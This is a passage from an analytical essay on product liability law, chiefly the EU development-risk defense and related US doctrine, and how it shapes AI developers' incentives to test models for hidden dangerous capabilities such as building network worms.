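European governments argued for ten years over whether manufacturers should pay for dangers that nobody could have found. The background was thalidomide, a drug that pregnant women took for morning sickness and that left many of their children with severe malformations. The first draft of a common European law on defective products, in 1975, met opposition because it made manufacturers liable for undiscoverable dangers, according to *Analysis of the Economic Impact of the Development Risk Clause* (Alaimo, Alessi and colleagues, 2004), a study for the European Commission by the Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research institute.

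The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) was a compromise. It makes producers strictly liable for defects, but Article 7(e), the development-risk defense, protects a producer that proves that "the state of scientific and technical knowledge" when it released the product "was not such as to enable the existence of the defect to be discovered."

Under the European rule, a developer who uses the defense has to prove that the defect was undiscoverable, once the victim has proved the defect, the damage and the link between them. In an American negligence case, the hospital in the worm example would have to show what a test that nobody ran would have found.

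The directive let each country drop the defense. Finland and Luxembourg dropped it for all products, Germany for medicines, and Spain for medicines and food. France dropped it for products derived from the human body after a scandal over contaminated blood. The directive also required governments to decide after ten years whether to repeal the defense everywhere, and they kept it.

### Whose knowledge counts

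Britain worded the defense differently in its own law, making it depend on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect." The European Commission took Britain to court, arguing that this wording turned strict liability into negligence because a company could win by showing that it had taken its industry's usual precautions.

In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice held that a producer using this defense must show that even "the most advanced level" of scientific and technical knowledge would not have revealed the defect. That knowledge counts only if it was accessible when the product went on sale. Industry practice and what the producer actually knew do not decide the matter. Britain still won, because the Commission could not cite any British court that had applied Britain's wording in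 a way that conflicted with the directive.

Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, who advised the court, gave an example of inaccessible knowledge. A researcher in Manchuria discovers a defect and publishes it in Chinese, in a local journal that never leaves the region. Tesauro thought it unreasonable to expect a European manufacturer to know about it. English lawyers call this the Manchuria exception. Alaimo and colleagues interpret it to cover unpublished research that a company keeps in its own laboratories, too.

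In the next major case, *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), the High Court heard claims from patients who had caught hepatitis C from donated blood. According to legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*, which reproduces the judgment, the 114 claimants were all infected through transfusions on or after March 1, 1988, the day Britain's product liability law took effect. The blood service, like everyone in the field, knew that some donations carried the virus, but argued that it could not have detected the infection in the particular bags these patients received.

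Mr Justice Burton rejected the defense because the risk was known, even though nobody could detect the defect in individual bags of blood (CMS, *The Hepatitis C case*). Once a producer knew or should have known that contamination was possible, it supplied the blood at its own risk, according to Mondaq's *Hepatitis C judgment*. That article estimates the compensation at more than £6 million.

Two years earlier, a Dutch court in Amsterdam had taken nearly the opposite view and accepted the defense. A patient had caught HIV from a transfusion although the blood had passed two routine tests. The court held that the supplier did not have to run experimental tests with equipment that was not yet available, and that awareness of a small remaining chance of infection did not count as general knowledge of the defect.

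For AI developers, the effect of the English ruling depends on how broadly the relevant risk is described. They all know that models can have abilities that tests miss, and if that is the relevant risk, the defense protects none of them. If the relevant risk is that a particular model can build a worm that spreads through hospital networks, the defense could often succeed. The narrower description seems to fit better, because a blood service supplies many bags of one product and knows that a few are infected, whereas each new model is a new design and every copy has the same abilities. But a developer whose last three models all turned out to have hidden hacking skills would look much more like the blood service.

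Courts may also have to decide whether the defense applies when a method of discovery existed but nobody had thought to use it. Alaimo and colleagues criticize a strict view under which the defense fails whenever the technical means of discovery exist. They give thalidomide as a counterexample. Laboratories could have tested the drug on pregnant animals, but they began doing so only after the harm was known, and even then they needed time to find a species that showed the effect. The same problem would arise if nobody had built a test for an AI capability, but a competent team could have built one in a month. The developer would be liable for missing the capability under the strict view but would have a defense under a looser one.

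Few defendants have won with this defense. In *The Economic Impact of Development Risk Clause*, a workshop presentation from the Rosselli study, Calderini and Cantamessa observed that courts seemed to interpret the defense so narrowly that it had little practical value for producers.

### The directive that applies from December 9, 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 law. It originally covered products released "after 9 December 2026," the wording that still appears in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). The old law continued to cover products released before that date, so neither law would have covered a product released on December 9. In May 2026 the EU corrected the wording to "after 8 December 2026."

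Models released before then stay under the 1985 law, which does not mention software. The new directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), expressly includes it. Its preamble adds that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers, and that software is covered whether customers download it or use it over the internet. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That could exempt some open-weight models, but probably not one that a company releases as part of its business.

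Software makers keep the development-risk defense, but Article 11(2) limits a different one. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after release. It can't do so if the defect comes from software it still controls, including from an update or the lack of a necessary one.

The new directive makes a larger change to the date at which courts assess knowledge. Under the 1985 law, that date was the product's release. The new defense also refers to the period when the product was "within the manufacturer's control," and a manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates. A developer that runs a model on its own servers therefore keeps control until it withdraws the model. Suppose the developer releases the model in January, an outside group publishes a test for worm-building in March, and a criminal uses the model to build a worm in June.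 Under the old rule, the developer had a defense if no one could have discovered the danger in January, but under the new one it probably has to answer for what the March test would have shown.

This reading is uncertain because the article joins the two dates with "or," so a developer could argue that ignorance at release is enough. The preamble does not settle the matter, because one paragraph mentions only the period of control, which favors the victim, while another repeats the "or." The text also does not make clear whether a discovery in March could defeat the defense for harm done in February. For open-weight models, courts will have to decide whether a developer still has the ability to update a model if it can publish a new version but cannot change the copies people have already downloaded.

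France had once tried something similar, denying the defense to producers that learned of a defect within ten years of release and did nothing about it. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2002 that a country could abolish the defense but not add conditions to it. The new directive has much the same effect as the French law across the EU, for products that a manufacturer can still update.

The directive also allows claims only by individuals, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they do not use professionally. The hospital could not recover its own losses under the directive, but patients injured in the shutdown might be able to recover theirs. They would still have to prove that the model was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. It is hard to say whether an ability that helps a criminal makes a model defective. The victim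 has a better argument if the model acted on its own, since the preamble says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for harm caused by that behavior. If a court finds a defect, the criminal's involvement does not reduce the developer's liability.

Compliance gives a European developer very little protection. The directive excuses a compliant developer only if legal requirements caused the defect, so a developer can't escape liability by showing that it ran every test in the EU code of practice. The directive also bars member states from capping damages, which the 1985 law allowed.

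Countries that already exclude the development-risk defense may keep doing so if they notify the Commission by December 9, 2026. A country that wants a new exclusion has to limit it to specific categories of products, justify it by the public interest, and wait up to six months for a nonbinding opinion from the Commission. A government could try to remove the defense for the most advanced AI models this way, but it could not follow Finland in removing it for all products.

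### How American courts have answered

The American cases began with *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 asbestos case brought by an insulation worker. The manufacturers argued that nobody had recognized the danger to such workers until the 1960s. The Fifth Circuit replied that a manufacturer must keep up with scientific discoveries as an expert would, and must test its own product as thoroughly as the danger warrants. None of the companies had tested how their insulation affected the people who installed it, so they could not defend themselves by citing a gap in knowledge that they had helped to create.

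New Jersey's highest court went further in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.*, a 1982 asbestos case, and held manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable dangers. The court reasoned that what science knows at any time depends partly on how much industry spends on safety research, so making companies pay for dangers they failed to discover gives them a reason to spend more. It also thought that manufacturers could spread the cost through their prices, and that trials about what scientists could have known decades earlier would be expensive and would confuse juries.

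Two years later, the same court largely retreated from *Beshada* in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). The case concerned a woman whose teeth had turned gray because she took an antibiotic, Declomycin, as a small child in the early 1960s. Much of the dispute was about whether the manufacturer should have recognized the danger from published reports on related drugs. The court held that a manufacturer is responsible for dangers that were known or that it could reasonably have known about, and limited *Beshada* to the circumstances of that case. But it required the manufacturer to prove that the information had not been reasonably available, because the manufacturer was better placed to know what it could have learned.

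Massachusetts also presumed that manufacturers knew of every risk until *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp.* (1998), a case about silicone breast implants. The state's highest court held that a manufacturer is not liable for failing to warn of a risk that was not reasonably foreseeable at the time of sale or that reasonable testing could not have revealed. It reasoned that the law should encourage conduct that companies are capable of, and that nobody can warn of an unknowable danger. Manufacturers are still expected to know what an expert in the field would know, and they must warn buyers about risks they discover after the sale. The new rule did not help Baxter, because the jury had also found it negligent.

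*Vassallo* and the European directive give developers somewhat different incentives. Under the directive, a court asks what the best accessible knowledge would have revealed, even if it was unreasonable to expect the developer to use it, while a Massachusetts court applying *Vassallo* asks what reasonable testing would have found. A developer could therefore win in Massachusetts and lose in Europe if the only adequate test was extremely expensive. The reverse could happen if no published work pointed to the danger but a reasonable company would have run its own experiments, although a European court might well consider that danger discoverable too.

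### What the defense rewards

Under an objective test of knowledge, a developer gains nothing by ignoring what others know. This is the main difference from the actual-information rule, under which a developer that doesn't look owes nothing. But an objective test doesn't reward a developer for creating new knowledge either. If the developer discovers how to find a hidden danger, it can no longer claim that the danger was undiscoverable. The effect therefore depends on which of the three kinds of capability the developer missed.

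If the developer did not run a known test, the defense fails and the developer faces the same choice as under strict liability.

The defense should also fail if the developer ran a weak version of a known test and a stronger version would have found the capability. This is an advantage of an objective knowledge standard over an ordinary duty to test, which can leave a developer better off with a weak test. If the court asks what the best accessible method would have found, the developer also pays for harm from capabilities that a weak test missed, so it has a reason to improve the test.

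The court can ask experts to run the best method of the time on a saved copy of the model, using only the tools and knowledge accessible then, so it doesn't have to judge how hard the testers tried. That restriction may be hard to enforce, because an expert who already knows about the worm will search in the right place. Lawyers will also argue about cost. McFadyen and colleagues' results on token budgets are public, so developers can now find out that testing with a small budget may miss an ability. Some scholars would exclude knowledge that a company could obtain only through "unfeasible economic efforts," in the words of Alaimo and colleagues, but the European Court of Justice did not mention cost.

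Disregarding the cost of testing would not necessarily lead to wasteful testing. A strictly liable developer that declines a $50 million test pays only for the harm that follows, so it can skip the test if it expects paying for the harm to be cheaper.

If no adequate test existed, the defense succeeds and the developer has no legal reason to invent one, such as the $10 million test in the worked example. Inventing a test also adds costs for later models. If the new test costs $2 million to run on each later model, the developer expects to spend another $3.5 million per model on tests and safeguards, or $17.5 million over five models. Under the new European rule, the developer may also have to run the test on older models that it still operates.

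A developer loses less by investigating if someone else is about to make the discovery. Alaimo and colleagues base much of their analysis on this point. Where outside researchers or many competing firms produce knowledge about safety, they think the defense gives companies a clear target and encourages them to keep up. Where a monopoly or a few cooperating firms produce most of that knowledge, the firms have an incentive not to advance the state of the art. They also expect the defense to work badly when technology is new and performance improves faster than knowledge about safety.

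Advanced AI has several of the features that make the defense harmful, including rapid progress and a few leading developers with most of the expertise. But these developers compete fiercely, and AISI, METR and academic groups also devise tests and publish many of them. The defense is therefore likely to do the most damage where outsiders cannot work without the developer's help, such as on tests that need access to a model's internal workings or to versions never released to the public.

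Suppose one developer invents a reliable test for whether a model can build computer worms and keeps it secret. Its rivals can still use the defense, because the knowledge is not accessible to them. Alaimo and colleagues suggest that the inventor might be able to use the defense too, since the "state of the art" does not include a company's private knowledge. If so, a company could know about a danger, release the product anyway and escape liability because it had kept that knowledge secret.

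A court would probably resist that reading, since a developer plainly has access to knowledge in its own files. The new directive's preamble makes this less certain, because it tells courts to disregard the manufacturer's "actual knowledge." That wording is presumably meant to stop companies from pleading ignorance, but a developer's lawyer could try to use it to keep an undisclosed finding out of the case. Victims could still bring a negligence claim under national law, where the developer's knowledge would count heavily against it.

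Some tests are neither fully secret nor published. If the inventor shares its test with two rivals under a confidentiality agreement, the test seems accessible to those rivals but not to other developers. If a government institute runs a test without disclosing how it works, the test seems inaccessible, at least until the institute offers to run it for any developer that asks. The European Court of Justice recognized that accessibility would be difficult to interpret and left the question to national courts.

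Publishing the test would end the defense for every developer, including the one that invented it. A company that cared only about its legal costs would usually keep the test to itself. It might publish if its own models were already safe and its rivals' were not, because the rivals would then have to buy safeguards that it did not need.

### Making developers pay for the unknowable

The alternative is hindsight liability, which judges a product by what is known at the time of the trial. New Jersey adopted it in *Beshada*, and Omri Ben-Shahar, a law professor, made the question the title of a 1998 article, *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?*

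The argument for hindsight liability is that a company responsible for undiscovered dangers will pay to discover them. The worked example supports this as long as the developer has enough money. Courts also would not have to decide what was discoverable, whose knowledge counted, or whether that knowledge was accessible. A developer that could not afford research would have a reason to release a risky model more slowly or to fewer people.

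Market pressure is unlikely to have the same effect. In a 1997 survey of the economics of product liability, Mark Geistfeld of NYU Law notes that many risks stay hidden for years and that buyers learn little about them from ordinary use. A seller can therefore keep a good reputation even if its product is less safe than it should be. The victims of a worm may never have been the developer's customers, so they could not have avoided the risk by choosing a safer model.

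In his work on remote risks, the law professor Alan Schwartz argued against hindsight liability on the grounds that companies cannot respond sensibly to dangers they cannot know about. A manufacturer can put a price on a 5 percent chance of a $400 million loss, but not on a danger that nobody has imagined, so it can't tell whether a research project is worth $10 million or which project to fund. It may then spend too much or too little on research.

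Alaimo and colleagues think that some firms would abandon useful products if the defense disappeared, while others would accept the risk or move dangerous work into a separate company that could go bankrupt. The insurers they interviewed said they could not assess development risks, and the researchers expect insurers to refuse coverage in the industries that need it most. They also point out that the largest disasters cause more damage than anyone responsible could pay for. They put the damage to the livestock industry from mad cow disease at 90 billion euros, far more than the makers of cattle feed could have covered.

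The pricing argument is less convincing for advanced AI than for many other products. Developers can't list every hidden ability in advance, but they know that new models often have some and know many of the areas where these would be dangerous. They can fund open-ended testing without knowing what it will find, as companies do with other kinds of research. An imprecise estimate of the risk may still lead to better decisions than treating it as zero.

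The objection about money is harder to answer. In the example, only a developer with more than $2.3 billion at stake would pay to invent the new test. Hindsight liability would therefore motivate the richest developers but have little effect on the rest, except perhaps to drive some of them out of the market.

### Countries with and without the defense

Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defense, while most of their neighbors kept it. Alaimo and colleagues tried to use this difference as a natural experiment and found almost no evidence that the defense had an effect. Finland ranked well above the European average on most measures of innovation. Of the producers that replied, 94 percent took no special measures when exporting to countries without the defense. Insurers asked companies about exports to North America but not to Finland or Luxembourg.

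The comparison could hardly have found an effect on how companies behave, even if the defense has one. Liability depends on where a company sells its product, and most large European companies sell the same product in many countries. Suppose that all the harm in the worked example would fall in Europe, with 2 percent of it in the two countries without the defense. The developer would then be liable for $80 million of the $4 billion. Its expected loss would be $400,000, which is too little to justify even the existing test. Removing the defense across Europe could change the developer's decision even though removing it in two small countries did not.

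Victims in Italy and Finland also had other routes to compensation, so the two countries differed less in practice than their product liability laws suggest. In Italy, which kept the defense, victims could often sue under an older rule on dangerous activities that required the producer to prove it had taken every suitable precaution. An Italian producer could therefore face nearly as much liability as a Finnish one. In Finland, an insurance scheme funded by drug companies already compensated people injured by medicines.

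Another limitation is that the study compared innovation and insurance costs, but not how much companies spent looking for hidden dangers, so it is not evidence about safety research. Finland's good record is evidence against the claim that abolishing the defense destroys innovation, though Finnish companies exported heavily to countries that had the defense.

The researchers asked companies about their search practices but did not measure search directly. Of the producers that replied, 47 percent said they told staff to keep up with the state of the art, and 27 percent said they had a formal procedure for following it. When asked what they would do if the defense disappeared, 36 percent said they would spend more on safety research, 32 percent would look for insurance, 24 percent would stop or greatly reduce innovation, and 8 percent expected no significant change.

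These answers fit the theory that the defense encourages companies to follow existing knowledge but weakens their reason to add to it. The support is weak, however, because only 24 of the 162 companies and producer associations contacted replied, so 36 percent represents about nine respondents. Most producers also wanted to keep the defense, which gave them an interest in predicting that abolition would damage innovation. American preemption law allows a clearer comparison because it has removed liability for some products but not for similar ones.

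Despite the thin evidence, Alaimo and colleagues recommended keeping the defense because they thought removing it outright would do more harm than good. They proposed industry compensation funds, independent safety research and stronger duties to monitor products after sale. They also suggested an alternative, "negligence in development risk," that deals more directly with search. Producers would remain strictly liable for defects that existing knowledge could reveal. For other defects, a producer would have to show that releasing the product was not reckless and that it had done reasonable research to extend what was known.

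In the example, a developer that made no attempt to invent the $10 million test would again expect to pay $20 million. If it made a serious attempt and failed, it would spend $10 million and owe nothing more. This gives developers a reason to do research without making them liable for every risk they fail to find.

A court applying this rule would have to decide what counts as reasonable research into a danger nobody yet understood. The researchers accept that this would be difficult and suggest using the rule only in cases with many victims. The rule would also leave developers with a slight preference for research that fails. A successful project would oblige the developer to buy safeguards, which cost $1.5 million on average. An unsuccessful project that looked serious would earn the same legal protection without that expense.

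## When test results become evidence against the developer

Suppose the chief executive approves the deeper test, and six weeks later the specialists report that the model can build a worm and get it into a hospital network. The developer now knows what to guard against, but it also has a document that could hurt its case in court. It could have foreseen that risk before paying for the test.

### What follows a bad result

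If the developer releases the model and a criminal uses it to attack a hospital, the hospital's lawyers can demand the report, because each side in an American lawsuit can obtain the other's relevant documents. A company can usually withhold its lawyers' advice, but it can't hide a fact just by telling a lawyer about it. Unless a special audit privilege applied, a technical report that engineers wrote to help decide on a release would be hard to keep out of the case. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, give examples of lawsuits about drugs, cars, tobacco and medical devices that involved disputes over what companies knew and didn't reveal. For one example, they cite a 2006 New York Times story headlined "Papers Show Guidant Considered Warning Doctors of Hazards."

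The report makes the hospital's case much easier. The hospital can use it to show that the developer knew of the danger, and the hospital no longer has to prove what a missing test would have found.

Knowing about a danger also creates a duty to act on it. Manufacturers generally have to warn of known dangers, including, in some states, those they discover after the sale. A warning would do little good here, because the hospital may never have been the developer's customer, and a public warning might alert criminals to the capability. The developer would probably have to add safeguards, restrict access or withhold the model instead.

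If the developer does none of these things, the hospital may be able to claim recklessness as well as negligence. In California, a jury can award punitive damages on top of compensation given clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. A developer can't consciously disregard a danger it has never noticed, so the report may make punitive damages possible.

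A bad result can also delay the release while the developer builds the safeguard. If the developer loses $100 million in profits to rivals during the delay, a 5 percent chance of a bad result adds $5 million to the expected cost of testing. Rivals gain much of that money, so society loses less from the delay than the developer does.

Routine monitoring creates similar records. Adam Raine's family is suing OpenAI, partly over how it tested GPT-4o. They allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the company did not intervene. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if the family's figure is right, it doesn't show that an employee saw the flags or that intervening would have saved him. Still, a company without a moderation system would have had no flags for the family to cite.

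In September 2025, two former Meta researchers told a US Senate subcommittee that, for legal reasons, the company's lawyers had restricted research into risks to children who used its virtual-reality products. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since the start of 2022. A court has to test this accusation before anyone can treat it as proved. Privacy law also limits what companies may collect about children under 13, so a lawyer who stops a study may have reasons other than fear of what it will find.

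### What the report costs at trial

In the version of the worked example with the imperfect safeguard, testing the model and installing the safeguard when needed costs $3.5 million on average. This leaves $4 million of expected harm, compared with $20 million if the developer releases the model untested, so society clearly benefits from the test.

How much the developer benefits depends on how often victims would win in court, which may differ between a developer that tested and one that didn't. The last column below shows how often a developer that didn't test would have to lose for testing to be cheaper.

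| If the developer tests, adds the safeguard and harm still occurs | Expected cost of testing | Testing is cheaper if untested developers lose more than |
|---|---|---|
| Victims never win | $3.5m | 17.5% of cases |
| Victims win half the time | $5.5m | 27.5% of cases |
| Victims always win | $7.5m | 37.5% of cases |
| Victims always win, and punitive damages double the award | $11.5m | 57.5% of cases |

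The last row is unlikely to apply to a developer that acted on the report, since installing a safeguard is good evidence against malice. But a jury might still decide that the developer should not have released a model it knew could build worms, even with the safeguard.

A developer may skip the test even when the report would not hurt it at trial. If untested developers lose only 10 percent of cases, skipping the test costs $2 million, which is less than any figure in the table. Testing would cost $3.9 million even if victims of a tested developer also won only 10 percent of the time. In that case the main problem is weak liability, and keeping the report out of court would not solve it. If the report had no effect at trial, the developer would test whenever victims won more than about 22 percent of cases. If the report raised victims' chance of winning to 50 percent, the developer would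 test only when victims of untested developers won more than 27.5 percent of cases. Between those two thresholds, the developer skips the test because of the report's effect at trial.

A safe harbor might protect developers that follow a framework that doesn't require the test, except when harm comes from a danger they knew about. A developer that doesn't test would then owe nothing, while one that finds the capability would lose its protection and face the costs in the table. Without the harbor, a developer that would lose half its cases whether or not it tested would choose to test, because testing costs $5.5 million and not testing costs $10 million. With the harbor, not testing costs nothing, so the developer saves $5.5 million by skipping the test.

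Dropping the exclusion would make a bad test result less damaging to the developer, which would keep its immunity, but it would also let the developer read the report and do nothing. The recklessness clause in Illinois's SB 3444 was meant to prevent that. A better exclusion would cover dangers that the developer knew about or that reasonable testing would have revealed. A developer could then lose its protection by failing to test, and would gain much less from ignorance.

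### When companies must publish what they find

Publicizing test results can discourage testing even if nobody sues. Polinsky and Shavell model firms that don't know how dangerous their products are but can pay to find out. Buyers bear the harm, so they will pay less for a product they think is dangerous.

If disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good results and keeps quiet about bad ones. Buyers are suspicious of silence, but they can't tell a firm that is hiding a bad result from one that never tested. The firm with the bad result therefore gets a better price than it would if buyers knew the result. If disclosure is mandatory, a firm that tests has to publish whatever it finds.

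A small example with new figures shows the difference. Ten potential buyers value a product at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $10. The product costs nothing to make and will do each buyer either no harm or $4 of harm, with equal probability. A firm that sets the most profitable price earns $25 if buyers expect no harm, $16 if they expect $2 of harm and $9 if they expect $4.

Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests earns $25 if the result is good and $9 if it is bad, an average of $17. If it doesn't test, buyers expect $2 of harm and it earns $16, so the test is worth $1. Now suppose disclosure is voluntary and half of all firms test. Buyers then expect about $2.67 of harm from a silent firm, which earns about $13.44. A firm that tests still earns $25 if the result is good, but it can stay silent about a bad result and earn $13.44, so the test is worth about $5.78.

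Mandatory disclosure reduces testing in this model but doesn't end it, because a firm can still use the result to set a better price. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite (1985) had earlier found that mandatory disclosure can also reduce testing when tests cost the seller nothing.

Firms can test too much. In the example, the test is worth only $2 to society even if everyone learns the result, but under voluntary disclosure some firms would pay more than that for it and then publish the result only if it was good. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better. Mandatory disclosure gives buyers everything firms know, but it may lead firms to learn less.

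Negligence liability doesn't change these results. Firms in the model take due care and owe nothing, so buyers still bear the harm and care about the risk. Under strict liability, buyers know the firm will compensate them, so news about the risk doesn't affect what they will pay. Whether disclosure is mandatory or voluntary then makes no difference to testing.

This last result holds only if the buyers are the victims and are fully compensated. A hospital attacked by a worm may have no dealings with the developer, and the developer's customers may care little about the danger to others. For AI, a developer's losses from publishing bad news are more likely to come from regulators, investors and future plaintiffs, and strict liability would not remove all of those losses.

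Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning implies that the test summaries that SB 53 and similar laws require give developers less reason to run optional tests. Developers must still run the tests they have promised, so the requirement should mainly discourage tests they left out of their frameworks. Mandatory disclosure would not have this drawback if regulators could specify exactly the right tests, but regulators seldom know enough to do so. For example, Polinsky and Shavell cite an American rule that requires bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and doesn't require them to test how long the brake cables last.

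### Companies that police themselves

The law professor Jennifer Arlen found a related problem in corporate criminal law. A company that monitors its employees deters some crimes, but it also helps the authorities discover others, for which they can punish the company. Suppose that without monitoring, employees commit ten frauds a year and the authorities detect one. With monitoring, employees commit six, but the company's records help the authorities detect three. The company has prevented four frauds, but it pays three fines instead of one.

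A company facing those fines might prefer not to monitor. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, summarize Arlen's answer as duty-based liability, which takes into account how much the company invests in monitoring and policing itself.

Strict liability causes the problem in Arlen's analysis but solves one in Polinsky and Shavell's model, because they differ on whether the company's own information affects how often it pays. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a strictly liable firm pays for all the harm, regardless of what anyone knows. In Arlen's analysis, the company pays only if someone detects the crime, and monitoring makes detection more likely.

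AI developers could face both situations. If investigators can use evidence from the attacker's computer to trace a worm to a particular model, a strictly liable developer will pay whether or not it tested, so it gains nothing by avoiding a bad test result. If investigators can trace the worm only through the developer's usage logs, the developer can reduce its expected liability by keeping fewer logs. Strict liability might therefore encourage developers to test before release but discourage them from keeping good records afterwards.

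### Wagner's case that ignorance pays

The fullest legal argument that companies profit from ignorance is about chemicals. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, tries to explain why no toxicity research was available for more than 80 percent of the chemicals on the market. The argument has four premises:

1. *Manufacturers could answer many of the open questions.* Some questions are beyond science in practice. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a chemical gives cancer to fewer than one animal in a million would take six million rodents. Many others remain open only because nobody has paid for ordinary tests. Manufacturers are best placed to run these, because they know what is in their products and can change a design before selling it.

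2. *Victims can't win without research.* Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure has to prove that the chemical probably caused it. Courts expect scientific studies, and if there are none, the case usually fails. Wagner calls this "immunity for ignorance."

3. *Nobody else is likely to do the research.* Victims can't afford it, and government laboratories are slow. By the late 1980s, a federal program had run animal cancer studies on 308 of the 594 substances that agencies had nominated, and each study took about six to eight years. Trade secrets often prevent outsiders from learning what they would need to test.

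4. *A manufacturer that does the research may be punished for it.* Some states protect manufacturers whose testing met the highest standard of the time, but plaintiffs often choose where to sue. If a jury decides that the testing fell slightly short, the manufacturer loses the defense and its own adverse results can help the plaintiff.

Wagner concludes that a rational manufacturer will often choose not to test. The duty to test doesn't solve the problem, because a victim still has to prove that the product caused the injury, and the missing test may be the only way to prove it.

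Wagner also challenges Shavell's result that strict liability leads companies to acquire the right amount of information. Wagner argues that it wrongly assumes victims have some other source of evidence. The objection is sound for slow-acting chemicals. If a manufacturer escapes liability whenever nobody has studied its product, strict liability has the same weakness as negligence.

The evidence that the law caused the lack of testing is weaker. Tests cost money, buyers seldom rewarded them, and regulators demanded few, so manufacturers might have tested very little under any liability rule. Wagner blames the law only "in part" and notes that nobody seemed to have measured how liability affects testing for slow-acting harms.

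The argument also fits some AI harms better than others. Wagner limits it mainly to injuries that appear years later and have many possible causes. A model that gradually harmed its users' mental health would be closer to the chemicals Wagner discusses than a worm that shuts down a hospital. The worm does its damage at once, and investigators may be able to trace it. Outsiders can also test a released model in days or weeks, so after the attack the hospital's experts might produce the evidence that the developer chose not to produce. They would need suitable access to the model and would still have to show that the developer should have found the capability in time.

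The fourth premise applies to AI more directly, because a developer's own report could be damaging no matter how the harm occurs. In *Commons Ignorance*, Wagner (2004) extends the point to regulators, who may impose more rules on a company that has assessed the harm it does. A 2023 follow-up, *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, argues that many companies have gone further and delayed or reduced their liability by controlling the scientific research.

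Wagner's remedy gives manufacturers a legal incentive to test their products. If a manufacturer hasn't done minimal testing, the court presumes that its product caused the injury, provided that the victim was exposed to it and has a serious illness it might plausibly cause. The manufacturer can try to prove otherwise. If it has done comprehensive testing, published the results and found little risk, it is immune from liability even if later research reveals a danger. Between these extremes, the ordinary rules apply.

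The middle category is a problem because, as Wagner concedes, the proposal gives a manufacturer no legal reason to continue testing after a minimal test produces a worrying result. The manufacturer has already met the basic requirement, and further research could provide the proof that victims lack. The minimal test could be a single laboratory assay on bacteria, which a court could easily check but which would miss many dangers. Wagner accepts this because a more demanding rule would require courts to make difficult scientific judgments. Under a similar rule for AI, developers might run one standard hacking benchmark and stop as soon as the score looked worrying.

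A company also has less room to avoid learning about its product's risks where regulators require serious testing, as they do for drugs. Schachtman Law's *The Knowledge Remedy Proposal* criticizes a related plan by the law professor Alexandra Lahav for overlooking how extensive this required testing already is. It adds that a single study of patients rarely proves that a product caused a disease.

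### Gilead and the duty that comes with knowledge

A long dispute over HIV drugs raised the question of whether a company's early research can oblige it to do more. Gilead Sciences began selling the drug TDF in 2001 while studying a possible replacement, TAF. It compared the two in a 14-day trial with 30 patients and stopped work on TAF in 2004. It resumed development in 2010, and regulators approved TAF in 2015, two years before the patent on TDF expired.

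Patients who had taken TDF and suffered kidney, bone or tooth injuries sued Gilead. They conceded that TDF was not defective, but alleged that Gilead knew TAF was safer and equally effective and held it back to make as much money as possible from both patents. Gilead said the small trial had not shown that TAF was better, and denied delaying it solely for profit. The courts never decided which account was right.

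In 2024 a California appeals court let the negligence claims proceed. It held that if a manufacturer has invented a drug that it *knows* is safer than its current one and at least as effective, it must use reasonable care in deciding whether to bring the new drug to market. A company that never compared the two drugs would not have that knowledge, so the ruling gave companies some reason not to study alternatives.

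The California Supreme Court reversed this decision by six votes to one on August 3, 2026. The ruling ended thousands of claims, according to Fierce Pharma's *Drugmakers don’t have ‘duty to innovate’, California court rules*. Justice Groban (2026) wrote for the majority in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* that drugmakers owe no such duty to users of a drug that isn't defective. A company can't really know that a new drug is safer before large trials, and the harm from stopping development depends on later results, regulators and doctors. The majority also worried that companies might "forgo early-stage research of backup candidates altogether," because plaintiffs could later use the findings against them.

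The court based this prediction largely on briefs from Gilead and its supporters, including the drug industry's trade association. It also said companies might instead delay good drugs until they had fully tested every alternative. Both reactions are possible, but the court had no measurements showing which was more likely. Justice Evans, dissenting, replied that drugmakers in other states face ordinary negligence claims and that Gilead had offered no evidence that useful work had stopped there.

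Gilead's victory would not help the developer with the worm report, because Gilead's research concerned a product it had not yet sold, while the report concerns the model the developer wants to release. Groban stressed that drugmakers remain liable for negligent design and for failing to warn of risks they know about or could reasonably discover.

The ruling is more relevant to a developer that has tested a safer version of its model and releases a different one. Anthropic made such a choice with Mythos 5, though the difference in test scores was within the usual variation. Under the court's reasoning, a victim probably couldn't win just by showing that a safer version existed, but could offer it as evidence that the released model was badly designed, so the developer's tests might still end up in court. An AI developer would also find it harder to argue that it could not have known. Gibson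 Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* (2026) notes that the court relied heavily on TAF not having completed large trials or received approval. An alternative version of an AI model, by contrast, may be ready on the same day as the one released.

### When records help and ignorance doesn't

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that documenting how a company manages risk can also protect the company, by making its products safer and reducing its liability. They cite research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that thorough records of good governance can significantly reduce an operator's exposure and help it get insurance and loans. They contrast this with Japan before the Fukushima disaster, where researchers found that the system encouraged "strategic overlooking" of "uncomfortable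 knowledge."

Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the care its makers took. A developer that found a danger and built a strong safeguard could then cite the safeguard in its defense.

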